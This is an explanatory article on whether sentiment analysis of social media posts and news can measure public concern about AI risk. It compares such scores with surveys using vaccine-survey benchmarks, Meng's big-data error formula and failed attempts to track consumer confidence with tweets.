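# Can Twitter and news sentiment measure public concern about AI risk?

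## How a sentiment score is made and how a survey differs

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. Researchers, institutes and companies run it on social media posts and news articles about artificial intelligence (AI), and often present the result as public opinion. In an opinion survey, the older method, a pollster draws a sample of people from a population and asks each of them the same question. Public concern about AI risk is the share of a population that worries about harm from AI, including human extinction, and how strongly those people worry.

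A decade ago, survey costs were already soaring and response rates falling, according to the University of Michigan's *Assessing new ways to measure public opinion* (2016), and a growing number of analysts were turning to social media instead. Posts cost little to collect and arrive every day. People write them without being asked, so the wording of a survey question can't influence what they say. Researchers can also collect posts from years earlier, while a pollster can't go back and run a survey that nobody ran at the time. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), for example, analyzed posts about chatbots on the discussion site Reddit from October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which uses Reddit to gauge how communities feel about data centers, notes that polls and public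 hearings often come late in a project.

Concern has a direction (worried or not), a strength, and a salience, which is how readily people think of the issue when nobody has raised it. These can vary independently. For example, someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI could cause a catastrophe, then not think about it again for a year. A survey question raises the topic, so it measures direction and strength better than salience. A count of posts comes closer to measuring salience, but only among people who post.

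It also matters which harms people are worried about. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers whether particular harms were relevant to AI research and development. About 82% agreed about economic inequality and 83% about oppression and discrimination, but only 42% about an existential threat to humanity. These were researchers, not the general public, but a single figure for "concern about AI" could not have represented all three answers. A survey or sentiment score that covers only AI in general doesn't show whether people are worried about their jobs or about human extinction.

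### From a search term to a score

In most sentiment studies, the analyst picks keywords or forums, collects the matching posts, discards irrelevant ones, has software label the rest, and reduces the labels to a number. Rahimzadeh and colleagues began with 849,603 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products. They dropped posts that users or moderators had taken down, which left 668,063. A language model found the names of companies or chatbots in about 363,000 of these. Of the posts that named just one, a language model labeled 20% positive, 38% negative and 42% neutral.

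A common way to condense such labels is net sentiment:

net sentiment = (positive − negative) ÷ (positive + negative) × 100

The score runs from −100 to +100. If 20 of every 100 posts are positive and 38 are negative, the score is (20 − 38) ÷ (20 + 38) × 100, or about −31.

The formula leaves out neutral posts, which can make opinion look more one-sided than it is. *The Infrastructure Divide* reports a 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 39% of Americans believe data centers harm the environment and 4% believe they help it. Net sentiment on those answers would be −81, which looks nearly unanimous even though more than half of the respondents gave neither answer.

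Errors enter at the first step, the choice of keywords. *Systematically Monitoring Social Media* (2018), a study of the 2017 German election on Twitter (renamed X in 2023), had trouble with the keyword "fdp", the initials of a German party, because French and Portuguese users often type the same letters. A skewed list does more harm than an ambiguous one. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) compared keyword samples with a baseline set of tweets. The full keyword list came close to the baseline's spread of political views, but using only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning keywords shifted it substantially. Most researchers nonetheless pick keywords ad hoc, according to *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024). In the case of AI, a search for "x-risk", insiders' shorthand for existential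 risk, will probably find a different group of people from a search for "ChatGPT".

An analyst can filter out unwanted posts after collecting them. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalog of errors in research on online data, points out that posts the query missed can be recovered only by repeating the collection. A query can miss relevant posts because people often express a view without naming the subject. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) gathered tweets on legal abortion by their hashtags and then deleted those hashtags. About 67% of the remaining tweets contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

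The next step is to label the text. *Stay Tuned*, a comparison of methods, sorts the software for this into three types. Word lists give each word a fixed score and add up the scores, so "AI killed it on my tax return" may well come out negative, though it is praise. Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled. Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, follow a written instruction and need no examples.

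Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their language model against 150 posts that three people had labeled by hand. The model scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect labeling. That score is respectable, but the remaining errors can change the net sentiment score. If a tenth of the posts labeled neutral were actually positive, net sentiment would rise from −31 to −22.

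Using a language model also requires choosing a model and wording the instruction. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best of those models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. A dishonest analyst could have made a nonexistent effect look statistically significant in 94% of cases by choosing among models and phrasings. Today's models are far stronger, which should help, since better labeling reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. Results close to the threshold of significance were the least reliable. The hypotheses concerned relationships, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's, so the 31% does not apply directly to a single overall score. It is more relevant to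 claims that sentiment about AI has risen or fallen, or that one group is more negative than another.

The last step, aggregation, involves deciding how much each person's view counts. Suppose ten people post about AI. Nine write one positive post each, and the tenth writes eleven negative ones. Net sentiment, the percentage positive minus the percentage negative, is −10 if we count posts and +80 if we count people. Sen and colleagues warn that treating every tweet as a separate individual amplifies some users at the expense of others, and several of the best-known Twitter studies did this.

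News articles go through the same steps, except that journalists and editors decide what there is to collect.

### Tone and stance

A sentiment classifier measures a text's tone, not its stance, which is the technical term for being for or against a named thing. The sentence "I'm sick with fear that Congress will kill the AI safety bill" is negative in tone, but the writer favors the bill. A worried person can also write a cheerful sentence, such as "So happy they're finally taking the danger of AI seriously." Some statements of position carry no tone at all. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example of a person who announces a vote for Joe Biden, who might be enthusiastic about him or might be choosing the least bad option. The strength of a stance therefore needs to be measured separately from its direction.

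Mohammad and colleagues had people label more than 4,000 tweets twice, once for stance toward one of five targets and once for positive or negative language. The target closest to AI risk was the proposition that climate change is a real concern. In the larger part of the data, 53.7% of the climate tweets supported the proposition and 3.8% opposed it, but 49.6% used negative language and 31.7% used positive language. The net formula gives these tweets a score of +87 for stance and −22 for tone.

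They also tested whether perfect knowledge of tone would be enough to recover stance, by converting the human labels for tone into "for" and "against" in whichever way worked best. On the climate tweets this scored 34.3 out of 100, worse than the 42.1 from giving every tweet the most common label. Tone was a much better guide to stance on atheism and Hillary Clinton. The error from using tone to infer stance therefore depends on the topic, and it was largest for climate, which is itself something people worry about.

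It would therefore be a mistake to cite the −31 from Reddit as evidence of public worry about AI. Some of the anger in those posts followed OpenAI's replacement of its model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users felt they had lost a friend. People who grieve for a chatbot do not necessarily fear AI. The labels do suit the study's purpose, which was to track reactions to product releases.

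### Three hundred tweets

A small sample from 2019 shows how quickly an analyst can get from a search term to a statement about the public. Krafft and colleagues wanted to confirm that the harms in their questionnaire for AI researchers also concerned ordinary people. Over three weeks in April and May they collected 300 tweets that matched "AI" or "artificial intelligence". One author read and coded them, and a second checked a random portion. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence at all; the paper's example of what else turned up is Allen Iverson, the basketball player. Of the 172, 8 related to existential risk, 6 to economic inequality and 7 to oppression and discrimination. The paper concludes that there was "significant public concern about these issues". (It also puts the share that touched on at least one of the three at 15%, although 8, 6 and 7 add up to 21 tweets at most, or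 12%.)

Eight out of 172 tweets is just under 5%. Even if the tweets were a random sample of everything people tweeted about AI, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. A bigger sample would narrow that range but would not fix the other problems. The coders recorded whether a tweet related to existential risk, not whether its author was worried, so a joke about killer robots could count the same as a plea for regulation. The 5% is also a share of tweets rather than people, so it is consistent with hardly anyone worrying about extinction, or with most people worrying about it but tweeting about other things.

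The sample is in a supplement, and the paper's main findings, on how researchers and policy documents define AI, do not depend on it. The sample does show that some people on Twitter were bringing up all three subjects.

### The same steps in a survey

A pollster starts with people instead of text. The pollster first chooses a population, such as all adults in the United States, and then a frame, which is a list that covers this population as nearly as possible, such as telephone numbers or a population register. Anyone missing from the list cannot be selected, and survey researchers call the result coverage error. The pollster then draws names at random from the frame. Chance alone will make the sample differ a little from the population, but the pollster can calculate the size of this error, which is about three percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000 people.

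Some of the chosen people then refuse or never pick up the phone. This nonresponse matters because the people who answer are not a random subset of those chosen. Respondents all hear the same question, but they may misremember or change their answers to make a good impression. Finally, the pollster weights the answers so that a group with too few respondents counts for its proper share of the population.

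A survey can therefore go wrong at every step, and falling response rates make one of those steps worse each year. But unlike a collection of posts, a survey counts each person once before weighting. It also includes people with no interest in AI, who can answer that they are not worried or do not know. On social media, these people mostly don't post about AI, so a sentiment score misses them.

### From a population to a post

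A sentiment score includes a person's view only if that person has an account on the platform, posts at all, posts about AI risk, and uses words that the analyst's query catches. People drop out at each stage, and if worried people drop out at a different rate from unworried people, the score becomes a biased measure of public concern.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 adults are worried about AI, and 50 people in each half post on Twitter. Of these, 10 worried people write about AI, compared with 20 unworried people, perhaps because the unworried ones enjoy the tools and like to show what they made. An analyst who collects posts from all 30 would find that a third of them are worried, when the true share among adults is half. Ten times as many adults would give 300 authors and the same wrong third. The error would remain even if the two halves matched perfectly in age, sex and education, because it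 comes from people choosing what to write about. If the worried posters had been more likely to write about AI, the score would have exaggerated concern. The direction of the error in practice depends on who posts about AI, and the analyst cannot learn that from the posts' tone.

Sen and colleagues built their framework, TED-On, by adapting survey research's list of errors to online traces. They keep its main division, between errors about who is represented and errors about what is measured. In *Measuring Public Opinion with Social Media Data*, Klašnja, Barberá and colleagues (2018) describe similar difficulties more briefly: identifying opinions in text, assessing how representative users are, and combining individual opinions into a measure of public opinion.

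| Step | What goes wrong with posts | Kind of error | Nearest equivalent in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of platform | Users differ from the population | Who | The frame leaves people out |
| Platform rules and habits | Length limits, moderation or fear of disapproval change what people write | What | Respondents shade their answers |
| Keyword query | Irrelevant posts get in, relevant ones stay out | What | Answers miss what the question was after |
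| Keyword query | People with a different vocabulary vanish, and frequent posters come up more often | Who | Some people have a lower chance of selection |
| Labeling | The classifier misreads the text | What | Coders misread open-ended answers |
| Weighting | The analyst guesses users' age, sex or location wrongly | Who | Weights rest on the wrong traits |

A keyword query can cause two kinds of error. If its list omits the words teenagers use for a subject, the query misses their posts, which distorts the measurement, and also leaves those teenagers out of the sample. Better labeling software doesn't correct either error.

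A difference between answering a question and posting underlies these errors. *Social Media Analyses for Social Measurement* (Schober, Pasek and colleagues, 2016) lists it first among the contrasts between survey and social media data. Survey respondents know they are taking part in a study and answer questions someone else chose, while people who post pick their own subject and, as *Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) observes, write for an audience. Posts are free of an interviewer's influence but not of followers' influence, so unprompted posts can still be guarded. Some accounts belong to companies or automated programs and don't express anyone's private opinion.

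Schober and colleagues nevertheless offer the best argument for using posts. They suggest that posts may not need to cover the whole population, to the extent that social media distills the same wider conversations that surveys pick up. A few hundred people who repeat what everyone around them is saying could be informative even if they are nothing like a random sample. Similarly, asking survey respondents which candidate they expect to win an election can predict the result better than asking how they will vote, presumably because they have been listening to others. But the argument requires social media to reflect those wider conversations fairly faithfully, and Frederick Conrad, a co-author, told the University of Michigan that researchers still had to understand how networks "amplify some Tweets and dampen others". If the argument holds for a topic, a score built from posts should rise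 and fall with a good survey of the same population over the same months.

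## Why a very large sample can still be wrong: the 2021 vaccine surveys

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who worry about AI, so we can't directly check how far off a sentiment score is. Vaccination is one of the few subjects that allow such a check. In early 2021, several American surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

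The largest survey, Delphi-Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. A group at Carnegie Mellon University ran it, and Facebook invited a random selection of its users every day. Typically only about 2% of invited users respond, so the respondents had largely selected themselves, much as people who post on Twitter do. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 responses per round. Axios-Ipsos had only about 1,000, from people recruited through a random sample of home addresses.

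By mid-May, Delphi-Facebook overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. Axios-Ipsos was off by 4.2 points. The conventional margin of error for 250,000 answers is about 0.2 points, so anyone who relied on that margin would have been very confident in a badly wrong number.

Bradley and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy by effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to have the same error. With an error of 17 points, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of fewer than 10. Household Pulse's was about 12.

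In a well-known precedent from 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 10 million people by mail. It predicted from more than 2 million replies that Alfred Landon would win the presidency with 57% of the vote, according to the website History Matters. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, and George Gallup had picked the right winner by surveying 50,000 people.

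Small surveys can also be wrong. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there overstated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, so its 25,000 weekly answers were about as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. But a telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly chosen people was also 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) checked 34 vaccination surveys against official figures and found a median error of 9.8 points. Axios-Ipsos did well because its respondents resembled the population in vaccination status. Random selection makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

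Part of the American gap may also come from the wording of the questions. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply by the designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) point out that Delphi-Facebook asked people directly whether they had had a vaccination. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and one of the answers was "Yes, I have received the vaccine". Unvaccinated people might find it easier to answer the Axios-Ipsos question honestly, because they can say yes on behalf of a relative. Nobody had tried both questions on the same population, so the size of this effect is unknown. But about 38% of adults had no dose by mid-May, and more than four in ten of them would have had to claim one for this effect to explain the whole 17-point error.

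### Where the error comes from

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derives an exact formula for the error of an average. The formula explains how a huge sample can provide so little information, and it applies to posts as well as surveys.

We can describe each adult with two numbers. X is 1 if the person is concerned about AI and 0 if not. R is 1 if the person is in the data and 0 if not. The average of X over all adults is the true share who are concerned, and the average of R is f, the share of adults in the data.

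1. R × X equals 1 only for concerned people who are in the data. The share concerned among everyone in the data is therefore the average of R × X, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the true share gives the error: (average of R × X − f × average of X) ÷ f.
3. The part in parentheses is the covariance of R and X. A covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by the standard deviation of each.
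4. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Dividing this by f leaves √((1−f)/f).

The result is:

error = data defect correlation × √((1−f)/f) × standard deviation of X

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and holding the view. It is positive if concerned people are more likely than others to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. The second factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the data. The third factor is largest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split, and is zero when everyone agrees.

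For the American Facebook survey between February and May 2021, Yang and colleagues report medians of 0.0079, 33 and 0.49 for the three factors. Multiplied together, they give an error of about 13 percentage points. The correlation of 0.0079 is far larger than the roughly 0.00006 that a random sample of American adults would typically produce. Random sampling keeps the correlation so small that the error stays small even after multiplying by 33, but nothing does this automatically when the sample isn't random.

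### If 1% of adults post about AI

Suppose that 1% of 260 million adults post about AI, that half of all adults are concerned about it, and that the data defect correlation is 0.05. The second factor is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points. An analyst who labeled every post correctly and counted each person once would find that 75% of the 2.6 million posters are concerned, compared with 50% of all adults.

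The effective sample size is approximately f ÷ (1−f), divided by the square of the correlation. Here it is (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 0.0025, or about four people, yet the conventional margin of error for 2.6 million people is only 0.06 percentage points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

By the usual standards 0.05 is a very weak correlation, but those standards are misleading here. When only 1% of people are in the data and opinion is evenly split, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, the value it would reach if every single poster were concerned. A value of 0.05 means that 1.5% of concerned adults post about AI, compared with 0.5% of unconcerned adults. Smaller gaps do less damage:

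| Data defect correlation | Concerned adults who post | Unconcerned adults who post | Share of posters who are concerned | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01% | 0.99% | 50.5% | about 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 1.05% | 0.95% | 52.5% | about 400 |
| 0.01 | 1.10% | 0.90% | 55% | about 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.50% | 0.50% | 75% | about 4 |

Using a large online survey of the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it, the same size as in the 0.005 row. At that value, the stated preferences of 2.3 million eligible voters would be as informative as those of about 400 randomly sampled voters.

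We can't tell from the posts alone which row describes posts about AI. Everyone in the data has R = 1, so we can't compare them with people who are absent from it. The sign of the correlation is just as uncertain. Estimating the correlation requires an outside benchmark, such as the CDC's count for vaccines or the election result for votes. For concern about AI, the best candidate is a good survey, which has errors of its own.

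Size does help once the data cover most of the population. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of people and gets answers from 60% of them with administrative records on 80% of the population, and on plausible assumptions he trusts the records more. Posts about AI cover a far smaller share of the population. Even data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be worth at most a random sample of 400 if the correlation were 0.05.

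The formula also assumes that the recorded views are correct. With posts, labeling mistakes add a second error, which can hide the error from an unrepresentative sample. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a population in which half the people are vaccinated, only vaccinated people answer a survey, and half of those misread the question. The survey's estimate is 50%, which is correct even though the sample includes no unvaccinated people. A sentiment score that matches a poll once may likewise do so because two errors cancel out.

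### What can be known without assumptions

If we assume nothing about the 99% of adults who don't post, the share of all adults who are concerned could be anywhere from 0.75% to 99.75%. The low figure counts only the concerned posters, who are 75% of the 1% who post, and the high figure adds everyone who doesn't post. The range is 99 points wide because 99% of adults don't post, so more posts from the same 1% would not narrow it.

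In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply the same arithmetic to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses (1.4%). The conventional estimate of Trump's support, leaving out the undecided, was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, it becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

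Any narrower range therefore depends on an assumption about the missing people. If between 30% and 70% of the nonrespondents favored Trump, the margin in this poll falls to 19.7 points. If support for him was 0 to 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the margin falls to about 5 points. Pollsters can defend such assumptions to some extent, because elections test them every few years and national polls usually miss by a few points rather than by 49. Sentiment scores for AI have not been tested in this way. In the invented example, an analyst who assumed that nonposters were within 10 points of posters would put public concern between 65% and 85%, when the true figure is 50%.

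Information about silent people would help more than additional data from vocal people. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer ratings, where people with extreme opinions are more likely to leave a review. Companies often have chat transcripts from customers who left no rating. When a language model estimated satisfaction from such transcripts, the worst-case range shrank by about 89%, assuming that, among equally satisfied customers, the model's estimates were unrelated to who left a rating. Nobody has an equivalent transcript for most people who have never posted about AI.

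### Weighting

Researchers usually try to correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting its demographic groups, a method called post-stratification. Both large vaccine surveys had already done this, and their estimates were still off by 17 and 14 points.

According to Yang and colleagues, 67% of Delphi-Facebook's American respondents were women, and weighting reduced this to 52%, close to the census figure of 51%. But the survey did not weight by education, and 79% of the weighted sample had a college education, compared with 61% of adults. Education can't explain the whole error, because Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

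Weighting assumes that within each group, the people in the data hold the same views as the people who are missing. If every group is evenly split and has the same threefold gap in posting as the invented population, 75% of each group's posts come from the side that posts more, and any weighted average of the groups is also 75%. Dominitz and Manski add that weighting doesn't narrow the worst-case range when nothing is known about the nonrespondents. Weighting can even make an estimate worse, because very uneven weights introduce an error of their own, as Meng shows.

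Correcting a survey works better with a fact that is closely tied to the opinion and known for the whole population. Yang and colleagues used the official vaccination count to correct the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy, and the typical error fell from 13 points to 1. This was a lenient test, because they used the small Axios-Ipsos survey both to estimate the link between vaccination and hesitancy and to judge the result. It still suggests what kind of fact to look for, but for concern about AI there is no obvious equivalent of a national count of doses.

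### Changes over time

Many users of sentiment scores would say they only want to know whether concern is rising. A score equals the true share plus an error, so a change in the score equals the change in opinion plus the change in the error. If a score is 25 points too high in both January and June, the difference between the two months is correct.

Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey by arguing that they designed it to catch sudden local rises in symptoms, which it can still do if its bias is constant or changes slowly. The share of respondents who knew someone sick did follow reported COVID-19 cases across states for much of the pandemic, though the relationship weakened for a time in winter. They also report a close match between survey and official vaccination figures over time within each state, but this is weaker evidence because vaccination only went up, and any two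 rising series will match like this.

Yang and colleagues found that the American survey tracked changes in vaccination much better than levels. Its median effective sample size was 10,113 for the week-to-week change, compared with 15 for the level. The survey also estimated the gap between the sexes fairly well, putting women 5 points ahead of men when the true gap was 7.

However, the figure of 10,113 makes the survey look slightly better than it was. It corresponds to a typical error of 0.7 points a week, when vaccination was rising by about 3.5 points a week, and the errors accumulated. Between early February and mid-May, the official share rose 46 points, from 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose 56 points, from 21% to 77%.

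The error can grow in this way even if everyone remains as likely to respond as before. In a simplified example from Reinhart and Tibshirani, half of the population answers surveys four times as often as the other half and is twice as likely to be vaccinated. When the true vaccination rate is 30%, the survey shows 36%. When the true rate is 60%, it shows 72%. The survey therefore exaggerates the increase by a fifth.

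The same thing happens with the invented AI posters if concerned people always post three times as often as unconcerned people. Their posts would show the right direction of change but the wrong size. A rise in true concern from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 25% to 43%, while a rise from 50% to 60% would appear as a rise from 75% to 82%.

A score based on posts may not even show whether concern is rising or falling. The Facebook survey asked a new random sample of users the same question every day, whatever was in the news. People choose for themselves whether to post about AI, and the news strongly influences who does. Suppose a prominent researcher issues a warning, and the share of concerned people who post doubles from 1.5% to 3%. The share of posters who are concerned then rises from 75% to 86%, although no one has changed their mind. If a popular new image generator instead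 triples posting among the unconcerned, the share falls from 75% to 50%. That happens to be the true figure, but a chart of the score would show concern falling sharply.

A change in the score therefore equals a change in opinion only if the whole error term stays the same, and an event big enough to move opinion is also likely to change who posts. Counting distinct authors is a partial check. After the researcher's warning, the count would rise from 1% of adults to 1.75%, and a jump like that is a reason to suspect that the score moved because new people joined in. A steady count is less informative, because one group can replace another without changing the total.

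## The first test: tweets and consumer confidence

Researchers can test whether a sentiment score tracks changes in opinion, even if its level is wrong, by comparing it with a survey that repeats the same questions. Consumer confidence, which is how optimistic people feel about the economy and their own finances, suits this test well because the University of Michigan has surveyed Americans about it since the 1950s, and by 2008 Gallup was polling on it every day. In 2010, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that the sentiment of tweets rose and fell with both surveys, but the match did not last.

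### A billion tweets

In *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues started with about a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. To measure consumer confidence, they picked out the tweets that contained the word "jobs" and checked them against a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. A tweet counted as positive if it contained any positive word and negative if it contained any negative word, so some tweets counted as both. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones.

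O'Connor and colleagues knew this was crude. The list counts "will" as positive because of the noun, so thousands of tweets that used the verb were labeled positive. They argued that such mistakes cancel out over many tweets, unless the mistakes are related to opinion. That is a fair defense of the labeling, but it doesn't address who was tweeting. O'Connor said in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon* (2010) that there was "no question that the Web is representative somehow of the population". But the number of Twitter messages grew 50-fold during the two years of the study, so the people tweeting at the end were probably quite different from those at the start.

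The daily score jumped around much more than the polls did. To smooth it, the researchers replaced each day's value with the average of the past 15 or 30 days. They also shifted the tweet scores forward or backward in time to see whether the scores or the polls moved first.

With 15-day smoothing, the "jobs" score had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's index (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relationship). With 30-day smoothing and the best-fitting time shift, this rose to 0.79. The correlation with the Michigan index was 0.64 when the tweets came 50 days before the survey. The tone of tweets containing "obama" had a correlation of 0.73 with Barack Obama's approval rating in 2009, but only −0.08 with support for him in the 2008 election polls.

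The paper openly reports other results that should have worried its readers. Tweets containing "job" had a correlation of only 0.10 with Gallup's index, and tweets containing "economy" only 0.07. It's hard to see why the public's view of the economy would show up in tweets containing "jobs" but not in these. The researchers also used tweets to forecast Gallup's figure 30 days ahead, fitting the model only to earlier data. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual figures. Forecasts from Gallup's latest figure alone did better, at 0.804, and adding the tweets raised the correlation only to 0.810.

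### Attempts to rescue the result

A team centered at the University of Michigan had found that the relationship between "jobs" tweets and the university's survey held through 2011 and then disappeared. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tried in 2019 to find out why and, if possible, to restore the relationship. They first repeated the original analysis for 2008 and 2009, using the same settings but taking 500 "jobs" tweets a day from a different archive. They got a correlation of 0.65, almost exactly the original figure.

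The researchers first suspected that irrelevant tweets were hiding the signal in later years, so they used an algorithm to sort the tweets into five groups. On average, about 8% concerned news or politics, 28% were about the writer's own job, and 27% were job advertisements. Another 12% had nothing to do with employment, such as tweets about Steve Jobs, and the remaining 24% were mostly links to articles and lists. If people's opinions about the economy had produced the original result, the news and personal tweets should have matched the survey best. But the correlation with the survey was 0.17 for news tweets, −0.23 for personal tweets, and 0.71 for job advertisements.

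The correlation between job advertisements and consumer confidence depended heavily on how Conrad and colleagues calculated the sentiment score. When they divided positive tweets by negative ones, the correlation was 0.71 for advertisements and 0.65 for all "jobs" tweets. When they instead subtracted negative from positive tweets and divided by all tweets, it fell to −0.24 and 0.00. They therefore found it unlikely that advertisements tracked confidence by reflecting the number of openings, which might affect how people feel about the economy.

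The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions. Suppose 40 of Monday's 100 tweets are positive and 20 are negative, while 10 of Tuesday's 100 are positive and 4 are negative. The ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, while the difference falls from 20% of all tweets to 6%. Conrad and colleagues also tried dividing positive tweets by the sum of positive and negative ones, which gave a correlation of 0.48. Net sentiment is the same quantity on a different scale, so its correlation would also be 0.48. The theory behind the method gives an analyst no basis for choosing among the ratio, the difference and the positive share.

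Better software still gave inconsistent results. For 2008 and 2009, Vader, a tool developed for social media, gave a correlation of 0.54, while TextBlob, which was trained on movie reviews, gave 0.18.

The year-by-year correlations also look more like noise than a real relationship slowly fading as Twitter changed. With the original settings, the correlation was 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011, 0.02 in 2012, 0.28 in 2013 and 0.41 in the first half of 2014.

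Another possible remedy was to match the survey's respondents to Twitter users demographically. If tweets reflect only the views of Twitter users, they should match the survey better after this change. Josh Pasek and colleagues tried this in 2018, but it did not restore the relationship, according to *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media* (Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021). Conrad and colleagues, some of whom had earlier published evidence for the relationship, concluded that it had probably been a coincidence from the start.

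### How two unrelated series come to match

A correlation of 0.7 over two years of daily data could still be a coincidence, because opinion polls and tweet scores both drift over time, and smoothing makes the drift stand out. Chance would almost never produce a correlation that high between two independent random samples of the same size.

Suppose a poll and a tweet score have nothing to do with each other, but both happen to fall steadily for two years. The steady fall accounts for 10% of the variance in each series, and random daily noise accounts for the other 90%. Because the two series share only the fall, their correlation is

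correlation = variance of the trend ÷ (variance of the trend + variance of the noise) = 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.10

Averaging each series over 30 days divides the variance of the noise by 30, from 90 to 3, and leaves the variance of a steady trend unchanged. The correlation rises from 0.10 to 10 ÷ (10 + 3), or 0.77, even though averaging adds no information about either series. If one series had risen while the other fell, the result would have been −0.77.

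Smoothing also leaves far fewer independent observations than there are days. Two years contain only about 24 separate 30-day periods. In 2008 and 2009, consumer confidence slid for about a year and then recovered, so a match with the polls is little more than one shared dip. An analyst who may also shift one series by up to several months can often make two unrelated dips line up. Conrad and colleagues found that the correlation tended to grow as they smoothed more heavily and moved the tweets further ahead of the survey, up to the 100-day limit they tried. They could think of no reason why Twitter users would be months ahead of everyone else.

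One safeguard is to count how often both series move in the same direction, regardless of how far. A long shared trend affects this count much less. Two unrelated series should agree about half the time. The "jobs" tweets and the Michigan survey agreed on 47% of days and 52% of weeks. By calendar month they agreed 16 times out of 23, and the probability of at least that many matches by chance is about 5%. But when Conrad and colleagues started each month on the second instead of the first, the count dropped to 14, which raised that probability to about 20%.

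A stricter test is to choose the keyword, formula, smoothing and shift using data from one period, then check whether they work on later data. The "jobs" score failed this test after 2011. Conrad and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an index based on phrases such as "fired" and "axed" closely followed American unemployment claims from 2011. The index began to diverge from the claims in mid-2014 and had not recovered when they wrote.

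### Placebo words

Later data take years to arrive. In the meantime, an analyst can run the same procedure on words unrelated to the subject. If those words correlate about as strongly as the relevant one, the relevant word's correlation is not evidence of a connection.

Ferg and colleagues did this for Donald Trump's presidential approval, which they regarded as the best case for Twitter because political tweets often make it clear whom the writer supports. They collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019 and compared their tone with an average of approval polls. They tried 2,745 combinations of 45 smoothing windows and 61 shifts, and the best gave a correlation of 0.516. They then repeated the search for each of 497 everyday words and symbols. Twenty-three of these (4.6%), including "enough", "walk" and "17", had a stronger correlation with Trump's approval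 rating than "Trump" did.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would beat it less than 5% of the time, so "Trump" just qualifies. But the share of placebo words that beat it changed as new data came in, and was mostly between 5% and 10% from mid-2018. Ferg and colleagues conclude that any signal is very weak, though 0.516 would have looked like decent evidence without the placebos.

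The same check is easy to run on a score about AI. If the tone of posts about "AI" follows a poll on AI risk, an analyst could test how well the tone of posts about "breakfast" follows the same poll.

In 2014, *Social media sentiment and consumer confidence*, by Daas and Puts, reported a correlation of up to 0.9 between the tone of Dutch social media messages and the official consumer confidence index. According to Ferg and colleagues, messages containing the Dutch words for "the" or "a" tracked the index as well as messages containing words about the economy, which is also close to a placebo test. The index the Dutch researchers settled on uses no economic keywords. It combines all public Facebook messages with tweets that contain personal pronouns.

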